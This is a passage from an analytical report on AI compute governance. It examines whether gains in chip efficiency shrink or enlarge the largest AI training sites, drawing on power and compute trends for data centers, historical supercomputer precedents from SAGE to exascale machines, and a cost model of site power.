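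MIRI's draft allows a faster response, because the head of its technical body could change the cluster limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. But inspectors would still have to find all the clusters the new limit covered. The draft's definitions could also miss some hardware, because a device counts as an AI chip only if its manufacturing process is at least as advanced as the 28-nanometer generation. A light-based chip made on an older production line would fall outside the rule until someone rewrote it.

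New hardware spreads more slowly than a new algorithm, which anyone can run on chips they already own. Manufacturers must mass-produce the new chips, and the largest developers are likely to get them first. Scher and colleagues rely on this manufacturing bottleneck, since one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. A sudden gain in hardware efficiency would be most dangerous if many factories could make the new hardware and small buyers could get it early.

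### Where the two views part

The largest sites could keep growing while the smallest sufficient site shrinks, so evidence for one view doesn't refute the other. The open questions are how strong each effect is and what could weaken it:

1. Has frontier power use grown while chips became more efficient? If it has, efficiency gains alone don't shrink the largest sites, though other causes may explain the growth.
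2. Did the largest computers shrink when their underlying technology changed? Earlier changes of hardware are the nearest precedents for a sudden jump.
3. Do cheaper chips and lower energy use change a facility's size in the same way? Barnett and Amodei reason from algorithms, which save both at once.
4. What happens to efficiency gains when a site's power supply is fixed? A developer who can't get more electricity may still use every available megawatt.
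5. What could stop developers from spending their savings on larger training runs? The performance ceiling in Pilz and colleagues' model is one candidate.
6. How fast does the facility needed for a fixed capability shrink? The answer determines how long any threshold stays useful.
7. Does training across several sites make each site smaller? If so, even a frontier run might not need one very large data center.
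8. Can inspectors find a small training facility, and how much would it matter if they couldn't? A hidden site adds little danger if anyone can download an equally capable model.

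## Has frontier power use grown while chips became more efficient?

The power capacity of the largest AI sites has roughly doubled every year since 2019, while each new generation of chips did more computation per watt. Data on supercomputers, data centers and individual training runs support this. Whether better chips slowed the growth, sped it up or made no difference is much harder to establish.

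### Supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, using public data from company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and automated web searches. Each system was on a single campus, contained chips suited to AI training and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The paper fits growth trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

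| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power capacity | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Compute per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |

These rates are roughly consistent. Multiplying growth in the number of chips by growth in performance per chip gives about 2.5, and dividing that by 1.34 gives power growth of about 1.9, close to the fitted 2.0. Power also grew faster than the number of chips, so power per chip, including its share of the other equipment, rose about 25% a year. An owner who kept total performance constant could have cut power by about 25% a year.

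Nearly all of the efficiency gain came from new chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that improvements in cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year, because AI data centers already used little of their power for either.

In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and a power capacity of 13 MW. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at about 300 MW, while Epoch AI gives 280 MW. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit and needed more than 20 times the power. At Summit's efficiency, it would have needed more than 650 MW.

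The pair shows the growth in power better than the growth in efficiency. Between them, compute per watt rose by only about 15% a year, less than half the rate for the whole sample. Summit also did not use the most power of any machine of its time. China's Tianhe-2, from 2013, needed 24 MW but no longer ranked among the ten fastest.

Owners reported only 15% of the power figures in the dataset. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, doubled the result to cover other computing hardware and added a margin for cooling. Where both reported and estimated figures were available, they agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97. But the figures describe peak capacity, not average consumption, and the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A few missing systems could change the growth rates, though probably not enough to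 turn a yearly doubling into a decline.

### The largest sites since 2024

Epoch AI has since tracked individual data centers, using satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI listed each site that set a new record for IT power from mid-2024 on. The last row of this table was still a projection when they published in September 2026:

| Date | Record site | IT power |
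|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |

A trend fitted to the first six records shows power growing 2.3× a year (90% interval 1.9–2.7×), which means it doubles every 10 months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the seventh as operating in November, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Over the full 26 months, the record rose 4.4-fold, slightly less than doubling each year.

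Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW, and Colossus 2 could be the larger site. The growth is more certain than the ranking, because the record has more than doubled even if the true 2024 figure was 1.4 times the estimate and New Carlisle is really at 740 MW. Campos and Cottier randomly varied the sizes and dates of the six records 10,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates ranged from 1.5× to 2.9× a year.

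Computing capacity has grown faster still. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had risen 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Growth in computing capacity divided by growth in power gives growth in efficiency:

**3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4**

This matches the rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which comes from chip specifications. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because, for most sites, Epoch AI calculates computing capacity by multiplying the site's power by the efficiency of the chips its owner is likely to use. Dividing capacity by power then partly recovers the efficiency figure used in the estimate. The errors are also large. When Epoch AI varied the computing records at random, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1×. Combining the extremes of the two ranges gives efficiency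 growth of 0.8× to 3.4× a year.

The two Colossus sites allow a better check because Epoch AI knows which chips they hold and how many. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents on 278 MW, or about 720 per megawatt. In mid-2026, Colossus 2 had 1.1 million on 946 MW, or about 1,160 per megawatt. That is a gain of about 60% in 16 months, again roughly 40% a year. The comparison covers only two sites with one owner.

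Developers are also concentrating computing power in their largest data centers faster than manufacturers are expanding the supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with 3.3× for the record site.

### Power for a single training run

A site's capacity isn't the same as the power draw of one training run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually within 10 km, whether or not a network connects them. Companies also use these buildings to run finished models for customers, train smaller models and do experiments.

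Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned systems with the largest known training runs. From 2019 to 2025, the systems consistently had about ten times the performance the runs required. The systems' performance grew 3.0× a year and the runs' requirements grew 3.4×, a difference that could be due to chance. The growth of the largest sites is therefore a fair guide to the growth of the largest runs, but a site can be much larger than a run requires. Sometimes the two are close in size, as when xAI trained Grok 3 on the original 150 MW Colossus.

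Epoch AI and EPRI also estimated the power of training runs directly, from what developers disclosed about their hardware. They found growth of 2.2× a year between 2018 and 2025. They then split this growth into its causes, in the arithmetical sense, by applying the power identity to yearly growth rates. Training compute has grown 4–5× a year, Epoch AI reports. With compute growing 4×, runs lasting 26% longer each year and chips becoming 40% more efficient:

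**4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3**

The result is close to the measured 2.2×, but other defensible inputs change it. Efficiency rose by only 26% a year in a broader set of chips, and using that figure would raise the result to about 2.5×. Using the growth in duration among the ten largest runs of each period, about 50% a year, would lower it to about 1.9×.

EPRI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, reportedly for 90–100 days. Grok 3, released two years later, took about 20 times as many operations to train, but its cluster had only about seven times the power. Its training may have lasted around 120 days, which accounts for a factor of about 1.3 of the difference. That leaves a factor of about 2.3 for more efficient chips and better use of them.

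Longer training runs and more efficient chips offset only part of the growth in training compute. Given the same growth in compute and run length, efficiency would have had to rise 3.2-fold every year to keep power use constant.

### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI expect training compute to keep growing at about 4× a year until 2030. They assume efficiency will rise by 33–52% a year, where the higher rate includes a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. They expect run durations to grow by only 10–20% a year, since developers want to release models quickly. Also, if a run would take longer than roughly 14–15 months, a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

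If training runs stop getting much longer, clusters have to grow faster to supply the same computation. The forecast therefore has power growing 2.2–2.9× a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. Pilz and colleagues extended their own trends to project 9 GW for the leading supercomputer in June 2030.

The sites now under construction support the lower part of this range. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. The forecast range also includes cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI usually estimates at about 20% of IT power for sites of the largest cloud companies. With that overhead, Fairwater would have about 2.7 GW, enough for any run in the forecast's range for 2028. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need a site one and a half times as large.

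A 16 GW training run would need about six data centers with Fairwater's power capacity. Epoch AI expects the seven US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, to pass 9 GW combined by 2029. No known plan for a single site comes near the top of the forecast, but a developer could split a run between campuses.

It is too early to rule out larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so work on a site for 2030 could begin as late as 2028. But the known plans suggest slower growth. The three sites that Campos and Cottier expect to set records in 2028 each have about half the power expected from the trend, and a line fitted to the projected records rises only 1.5× a year. At that rate, a record of 2.7 GW in mid-2028 would be followed by one of about 6 GW in mid-2030. Campos and Cottier call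 this weak evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on five projected sites whose schedules may change.

Growth in computing capacity may slow less than growth in power. Epoch AI expects the record for computing capacity to return to its trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents. At a projected 1,676 MW, Hyperion would have almost twice as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2. Efficiency would then account for more of the growth in computing than it has so far, though the largest site would still get bigger.

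### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Putting Summit and Colossus into the rebound formula gives a rebound of roughly 4,000%. As with the Scottish blast furnaces, that figure includes growth that would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe what developers would have built if chips had never become more efficient, and the available data are consistent with very different answers.

Take the EPRI example, in which power grows 2.3× a year and efficiency 1.4×:

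| Without the efficiency gains, developers would have... | Power growth without the gains | Effect of the gains on power | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained the same models on the same schedule | 3.2× a year | slower growth | 0% |
| built sites with the same power and trained smaller models | 2.3× a year | none | 100% |
| invested less, because computation was a worse buy | 1.8× a year, for example | faster growth | above 100% |

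In the first case, efficiency gains have greatly slowed the growth in power use, which would have been about 320-fold over five years instead of 60-fold. In the third case, better chips are one reason the sites are so large, as Jevons would have expected.

EPRI gives a reason to take the first case seriously. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2018, despite large changes in how developers build and train models. Larger runs need more training data and more preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare however good the chips are. If this work limits how fast compute grows, more efficient chips mostly save power. But chip efficiency also improved fairly steadily over the same years, so there is no period without gains for comparison. Those gains could just as well have caused the steady growth in compute.

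Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to investment. In 2019 governments owned the largest systems and used them for science. Companies then showed that large models could be profitable. This attracted money for larger systems, which produced better models. Spending has risen fast enough to contribute to the growth. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, has grown 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But investment and efficiency aren't fully separate explanations. If investors paid for larger systems partly because each dollar and each watt bought more computation, some of the growth in investment was a rebound effect.

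Companies and the public sector had similar chips but different budgets. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7× a year, while that of leading government and university systems grew 1.9×. Assuming that efficiency improved by 1.34× a year in both groups, power grew about 2.0× a year for companies and 1.4× for the public sector. Because the efficiency gains were similar, something else, probably money, explains the difference in power growth. Efficiency may still have affected the companies' power use, since a company that can sell the extra computation has more reason to respond to a better chip than a laboratory with a fixed budget.

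Traditional supercomputers differ even more. Pilz and colleagues cite research by Benhari and others, who found that the performance of the fastest machine on the Top500 list grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023. The efficiency of the most efficient machines rose by a factor of 1.31 a year in the last decade of that period, almost as fast as for AI supercomputers. Dividing performance growth by efficiency growth suggests that power use grew by only about 10% a year. This estimate is rough because the rates cover different years and different machines, but it is far below a yearly doubling. Efficiency gains of about 30% a year clearly don't always produce rapid growth in power use.

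A sudden change in efficiency would be more informative than a steady trend. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was one, although the gain came from algorithms rather than chips. EPRI notes that every large US cloud company afterward announced a substantial increase in AI investment for 2025. That counts against the idea that efficiency quickly reduces spending, but the companies may have decided on those increases before R1 appeared.

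In Pilz and colleagues' data, efficiency jumps clearly with each chip generation, so researchers could test whether developers enlarge or shrink their planned sites after a chipmaker announces a new generation. Seven power records are too few for this test, and four of them are from Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI estimates that the site's power rose 2.6-fold in 16 months while its computing capacity per megawatt barely changed, so Amazon expanded it mainly by adding computing hardware of similar efficiency.

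US export controls come closer to an experiment, because they cut Chinese developers off from the most efficient chips for reasons unrelated to demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Less efficient chips should lead Chinese developers to build sites that use more power if rebound is weak, and less power if it is above 100%. But the controls also affect the number and price of chips that developers can buy, so a simple comparison of Chinese and American sites would not isolate the effect of efficiency.

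The most direct evidence would be a developer's internal plans for a single site, from before and after the developer learned how efficient its next chip would be.

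## Did the largest computers shrink when their underlying technology changed?

AI sites have grown since 2019 without a fundamental change in how chips compute, so their growth isn't evidence of what a new kind of hardware would do. The fastest computers have gone through such changes, with mixed effects on their power use. After designers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and integrated circuits, the fastest computer of 1976 drew less than a sixth of the power of a leading machine of 1958. From the 1990s on, designers linked thousands of microprocessors together, and power use climbed back into the megawatts.

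| Machine | Year | Technology | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | Vacuum tubes | 5 × 10<sup>3</sup> | about 150 kW |
| AN/FSQ-7 | 1958 | Vacuum tubes | 8 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 750 kW to 3 MW |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | Integrated circuits, one processor | 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 115 kW |
| ASCI Red | 1999 | 9,632 microprocessors | 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 850 kW |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 5,120 vector processors | 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3.2 MW |
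| Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 131,072 low-power processor cores | 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.4 MW |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 3.1 million processor cores | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 17.8 MW |
| Frontier | 2022 | Microprocessors and GPUs | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 21 MW |
| LineShine | 2026 | 13.8 million processor cores | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 42 MW |

The figures from ASCI Red to Tianhe-2 come from *Supercomputers* (2014), a history by the computer designer Gordon Bell. LineShine, a Chinese machine, was still first in the November ranking by TOP500 (2026). The speeds are only roughly comparable because those for ENIAC and the AN/FSQ-7 count additions, the Cray-1's is a theoretical peak, and the rest are results on Linpack, a benchmark that solves large systems of equations.

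Large efficiency gains accompanied both a fall and a rise in the power use of the largest computers. Power use fell by about 85% or more between the AN/FSQ-7 and the Cray-1, while operations per watt rose more than 10,000-fold. It then rose sevenfold between the Cray-1 and ASCI Red, even though operations per watt increased about 2,000-fold.

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since ENIAC, roughly a trillionfold gain by 2009. Their series includes personal computers as well as giant machines, but the table shows a similar gain for the leading machines alone. From ENIAC to LineShine, operations per watt rose by a factor of about 1.6 trillion, while power rose by a factor of about 280. Nearly all of the increase in speed came from efficiency, yet the leading machine still ended up far larger.

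### From vacuum tubes to the Cray-1

The AN/FSQ-7 was the computer used in SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defense network. It combined reports from many radars and helped direct fighters and missiles toward intruders. Each site had two of the computers, one working and one on standby, and a large system of displays.

Its power use is uncertain by a factor of four. In *Computing System Descriptions* (1961), a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, IBM gives 750 kW for the pair of computers. The System Development Corporation, which used an AN/FSQ-7 to develop SAGE software, reported 1,500 kW for the computer and 288 kW for cooling. Its installation weighed 113 tons, compared with 275 tons for IBM's pair, so it was probably a single machine. Two such machines would need 3 MW, the figure histories usually quote, but 1,500 kW may be the capacity of the power supply rather than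 what the computer drew.

A laboratory that only needed calculations would not have bought a standby computer and rooms full of displays. But halving IBM's lower power figure to allow for this still leaves 375 kW, more than three times what the Cray-1 drew, for about 1/2,000 of the Cray-1's speed.

According to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*, the Cray-1 was the world's fastest computer from 1976 to 1982 and used enough power for about 10 homes. It sold for up to $10 million. Its customers were mostly laboratories that wanted fast calculation, whereas the Air Force bought SAGE for continuous protection against bombers. Starting with ENIAC instead of SAGE also changes the comparison. ENIAC drew only slightly more power than the Cray-1, so the leading machine's power use would appear roughly constant over 30 years.

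As with the Scottish blast furnaces, much of the efficiency gain from transistors went into building more computers. BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) found that most vacuum-tube systems had about 710 tubes per kilowatt, while a sample of transistor systems had about 6,000 transistors per kilowatt. US investment in computers rose from $10 million a year in 1953 to over $1 billion by 1961. According to Bell, about 80 Cray-1s were later sold. Each needed at most 115 kW, so running all of them at once would have taken about 9 MW.

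The power needed to match an old record also fell quickly. In the late 1980s, Ardent sold 2,000 "personal supercomputers" that were about as fast as the decade-old Cray-1. Bell reports that together they did more arithmetic per month than all of Cray Research's machines. *Green Supercomputing Comes of Age* (Feng, Feng and Ge, 2008) describes Green Destiny, a 240-processor cluster that began operating at Los Alamos in 2002. It took up 5 square feet, drew 5 kW and reached 101 billion operations per second on Linpack, compared with 60 billion for the world's fastest computer in 1993. It ran for two years in a dusty warehouse at 85°F without cooling.

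### A smaller computer for underground bunkers

The AN/FSQ-32, the planned successor to the AN/FSQ-7, is a closer comparison because IBM designed it for the same customer and the same job. It used transistors, and when the Air Force announced it in 1958, planners expected it to have about seven times the computing capability of the AN/FSQ-7 in less space.

| | AN/FSQ-7, one of a pair | AN/FSQ-32 |
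|---|---|---|
| Main components | about 25,000 tubes | 201,000 transistors |
| Time for one addition | 12 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds |
| Power without cooling | 375–1,500 kW | 107–203 kW |
| Weight | 113–138 tons | 66–91 tons |

The ranges for the AN/FSQ-32 run from its initial configuration to an expanded one with more storage. According to BRL, cooling the expanded machine and its rooms took another 345 kW, more than the computer itself used. The total of about 550 kW was less than a third of the power the System Development Corporation reported for its AN/FSQ-7 with cooling.

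At the AN/FSQ-7's efficiency, seven times the capability would have needed between 2.6 and 10.5 MW, but the expanded AN/FSQ-32 needed 0.2 MW. The rebound formula then gives about 12–50%, depending on which power figure for the AN/FSQ-7 is right. The Air Force would have received a smaller and much more capable computer.

It wanted both because it planned to move air-defense centers underground. In November 1958 the Air Defense Command planned 13 of the new computers, ten of them for "Super Combat Centers", most in bunkers hardened against nuclear attack. The Defense Department halted production in December 1959, and the program had ended by March 1960. A presidential committee had concluded that a nuclear blast could cut the centers' communications even if engineers could protect the centers themselves.

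A small computer was helpful for an underground site but not strictly necessary. The Canadian bunker intended for an AN/FSQ-32 opened in 1963 with a vacuum-tube AN/FSQ-7. The Air Force instead put smaller transistor computers at radar stations above ground so that the network could survive the loss of its main centers. Efficient hardware had made it practical to spread the work over more sites.

SAGE had a defined job, which limited how much extra computation was worth buying. The Air Force also had a military reason to want a compact machine. A government training a model in secret might make a similar choice. A company trying to build the best model on the market has much less reason to stop at sufficient capability.

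### Work that divides across many processors

One reason nobody used the efficiency gains of the 1970s to build a 3 MW Cray is that the software of the time couldn't have made good use of such a machine. Efficiency gains are worth using to build a larger machine only if the extra hardware speeds up the work.

The Cray-1 had a single processor, which would have been slower if spread over a large hall because signals had to cross it many millions of times a second. Light travels only about 12 feet during one tick of the machine's clock, and signals in a wire are slower. Seymour Cray therefore kept every wire under about 3 feet and packed the circuits tightly around a central column. Bell describes the same constraint on Cray's earlier CDC 6600, a transistor machine from 1964 whose parts were so close together that it needed refrigeration.

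The alternative was to add processors, but many programs contain steps that have to run one after another. In the 1960s Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the gain. If a fraction *s* of the work is sequential and N processors share the rest, then:

**speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

If 5% of a program's work must be done sequentially, 32 processors run it about 12.5 times as fast as one processor, and 1,000 processors run it only 19.6 times as fast. Adding more processors can never make it more than 20 times as fast. Going from 32 processors to 1,000 would therefore take about 30 times as much hardware and electricity to run the program about 57% faster.

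Sharing one memory among many processors was difficult too. Cray Research's machines went from one processor to 4, 8, 16 and then 32 in the T90 of 1995, which cost $39 million. Bell reports that only one 32-processor T90 was delivered. By then a rival design had overtaken shared memory. In this design, each processor had its own memory and exchanged messages with the others over a network.

Skeptics doubted that such machines would be useful. In 1985 Alan Karp offered $100 to anyone who could make a real scientific program run 200 times as fast by using many processors. Two years later a team at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speedups of 400–600 with 1,024 processors. They did it by enlarging the problems. A weather simulation, for example, can use a finer grid on a bigger computer, which adds work that divides well while the sequential part grows little. John Gustafson, a member of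 the team, expressed this as:

**speedup = s + (1 − s) × N**

Here *s* is the sequential share of the running time on the large machine. If that share is 5%, then 1,000 processors do about 950 times as much work as one processor in the same time. The two formulas give the same speedup for any single program, but their general answers differ because Amdahl held the problem size fixed and Gustafson let it grow.

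Once scientists had rewritten their software, which took over a decade, adding processors became the main way to build a faster computer. The top speed had grown by about 40% a year during the Cray era, but from 1993 it doubled every year. ASCI Red, installed at Sandia in 1997, filled 74 cabinets, and an upgrade by 1999 brought its power draw to 850 kW. Japan's Earth Simulator drew more than 3 MW in 2002.

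The timing fits the idea that power use could grow because work could be divided among processors, but funding and the reasons for it changed in the same years. The US Department of Energy paid for ASCI Red and its successors because it needed simulations to maintain nuclear weapons, and it saw no American company ready to supply a suitable machine. More funding could have raised the power use of any design that could be scaled up.

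Bigger budgets explain only part of the increase. IBM's Stretch, a leading machine of 1961, was a $10 million project, about the price of the most expensive Cray-1. Frontier cost about $600 million, roughly 12 times as much as that Cray-1 after inflation, but it drew about 180 times as much power, or about 15 times as much per inflation-adjusted dollar. A modern supercomputer contains far more working silicon per dollar, which takes more electricity to run.

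AI training resembles the simulations in Gustafson's argument. Developers already divide a training run among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and when they get a bigger cluster, they usually train a larger model or use more data. The obstacle that kept the Cray-1 small doesn't apply to AI training at today's scale.

That conclusion might not carry over to radically different hardware. If a new device did arithmetic a thousand times as efficiently as a GPU but exchanged results with its neighbors no faster, it might spend most of its time waiting for data. A developer could then gain more from a few devices packed close together than from a hall full of them, and the largest site might shrink, as it did in Cray's time. If communication improved as much as arithmetic, the closer precedent would be ASCI Red, and the largest site might not shrink.

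### Short-lived falls in power since 2002

Even after processors could be added almost freely, some new record holders used less power than the machines they beat. Bell's figures include three clear cases:

| Previous leader | New leader | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 7.8 times as fast | 55% lower |
| Jaguar, 2009 | Tianhe-1A, 2010 | 1.5 times as fast | 42% lower |
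| K computer, 2011 | Titan, 2012 | 1.7 times as fast | 35% lower |

Each of the three new leaders used a different kind of processor from the machine it replaced. Blue Gene/L was built from slow, low-power chips originally designed for embedded devices. Tianhe-1A and Titan added GPUs.

None of these savings lasted. In 2009, Jaguar used more power than the Earth Simulator had, four years after Blue Gene/L reached the speed in the table. The K computer exceeded Jaguar's power a year after Tianhe-1A, and Tianhe-2 exceeded the K computer's a year after Titan. Power may have taken longer to return to the Earth Simulator's level, because Feng and colleagues put that machine at 12 MW instead of 3.2 MW. Cooling explains only part of the difference, since their rule of thumb is 0.7 MW of cooling for each megawatt of computing. If 12 MW is right, the K computer in 2011 was the first later leader in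 Bell's list to exceed it.

The table shows that a more efficient design can take the record with a smaller machine, and that competitors can soon use similar technology on a larger scale. These machines belonged to different laboratories in three countries, so the table isn't evidence that any one owner enlarged a site in response to better chips.

### The 20 MW limit for exascale computers

In early 2008 Feng and colleagues warned that without new technology, a computer capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need 75–100 MW, including cooling. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, reached that speed that May with 2.35 MW, or about 4 MW with cooling by their rule of thumb. Their estimate assumed no innovation, but it was still about 20 times too high.

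The next goal was exascale, 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At Tianhe-2's efficiency, an exascale machine would have drawn about 525 MW. Bell expected one by 2018–2020, drawing 50–100 MW. The US Department of Energy had by then adopted a target of about 20 MW, which required about 26 times Tianhe-2's efficiency. Electricity costs were a large part of the reason for the target. At the rate of $1 million per megawatt-year that Feng and colleagues used, power would cost $20 million a year for a 20 MW machine and more than $500 million a year for a 525 MW machine.

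Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached exascale in 2022 on about 21 MW. It was over 30 times as fast as Tianhe-2 and drew less than 20% more power. The rebound formula gives about 119%, because speed grew slightly more than efficiency. But the power limit kept the site from growing much. The limit may also have delayed Frontier, which arrived at least two years later than Bell had expected.

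The agency that paid for the computer chose the limit, which has since loosened. The efficiency that TOP500 reports for El Capitan, the American machine that led the ranking before LineShine, implies a draw of about 30 MW. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives 42.2 MW for LineShine. Its builders took the record with a larger but less efficient machine. LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan but draws 42% more power, and it does 52 billion operations per second per watt, compared with El Capitan's 61 billion.

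LineShine is also not the largest computer in the world. Companies don't have to enter their AI systems in the ranking, and The Express Tribune (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a technology-policy researcher at the University of California, as saying that LineShine would not make the top five if the biggest cloud companies submitted theirs. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 25 times LineShine's power.

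## Do cheaper chips and lower energy use change a facility's size in the same way?

A site's power use depends on how much its owner spends and how many watts its hardware draws per dollar. Cheaper chips raise watts per dollar, while chips that use less energy lower it. The Frontier supercomputer draws about 15 times as much power per dollar as the Cray-1 did.

### Power at a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a yearly budget B for computing. Each unit of computation costs k in hardware, with the purchase price spread over the hardware's life. It also takes e units of energy, at a cost of w each. A unit of computation then costs k + we in total, and the budget buys

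**C = B ÷ (k + we)**

Power is proportional to the energy the site uses in a year, which is C × e:

**power ∝ Be ÷ (k + we) = B ÷ (k/e + w)**

The ratio k/e is the cost of hardware per unit of energy it uses. When chips get cheaper, this ratio falls, and the same budget buys equipment that draws more power. When chips use less energy per operation, the ratio rises, and the site draws less power. If k and e fall by the same factor, the site's power draw does not change.

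Suppose a dollar's worth of computation takes 95 cents of hardware and 5 cents of energy. Halving the energy per operation lowers the price of that computation to 97.5 cents, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy only 2.6% more of it. Power falls to 1.026 × 0.5, or about 0.51, of its old level. Halving the hardware cost instead lowers the price to 52.5 cents, so the developer can buy 1.9 times as much computation. Power also rises to 1.9 times its old level, because each operation needs as much energy as before.

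Electricity isn't the only cost that depends on power. A site also needs transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment, and if w includes their yearly cost, about 30% of the total depends on watts. The table gives each result as a multiple of the old level, for both shares:

| Change | Computation bought (5%, 30%) | Site power at 5% | Site power at 30% | Power for a fixed training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
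| Energy per operation halves | 1.03, 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Hardware cost halves | 1.90, 1.54 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Both halve | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Energy per operation falls 100-fold | 1.05, 1.42 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| Both fall 100-fold | 100, 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Amodei and Barnett were describing the third row, since a better algorithm saves both hardware and energy. They didn't discuss the fourth row, where energy per operation falls a hundredfold and chip prices don't change. In that case, a developer with a fixed budget would go from a 1 GW site to one of 11–14 MW, because electricity was such a small part of the cost that saving nearly all of it would free little money for more chips.

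The last column is for someone who wants to repeat a particular training run as cheaply or discreetly as possible. The power they need depends only on e, so cheaper chips don't make the site easier to hide.

Cheaper chips can increase a facility's power use only so far, because the developer still has to pay for energy. Even with free chips, the same budget could buy at most 20 times the original power if energy had been 5% of the cost, or 3.3 times if 30% of the cost had depended on power use.

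### How much of the cost depends on power

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated what developers had spent on models up to 2023. Energy made up 2–6% of the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That cost includes researchers' pay (29–49%), which isn't part of the cost of a unit of computation. For the final training run alone, excluding staff, the average cost was 44% chips, 29% other server parts, 17% networking between servers and 9% energy.

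These figures include hardware costs only for the part of the hardware's life that each run used up. On that basis, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, although its hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The figures also exclude the cost of the data center itself.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives newer estimates that cover the whole site. It estimates that a typical 1 GW data center in the United States costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the capital spread over the equipment's life, the total is $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and losses. On those assumptions, the site uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a cost of about $0.59 billion, or 7% of the annual total.

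The share of total cost that depends on watts is larger, and it can be calculated from how the model spreads capital costs over time. Each dollar spent on servers and networks counts as 24 cents a year, while each dollar spent on the facility counts as 13 cents, because buildings and transformers outlast chips. At those rates, capital costs of $7.6 billion a year mean that the $38 billion is roughly $24 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for the facility. The facility therefore accounts for about $1.8 billion a year, or 21% of the total cost. Adding electricity brings the share that depends on watts to 28%.

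Two other estimates of construction costs roughly agree. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt of server power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports the research firm Bernstein's estimate that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of construction spending, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers.

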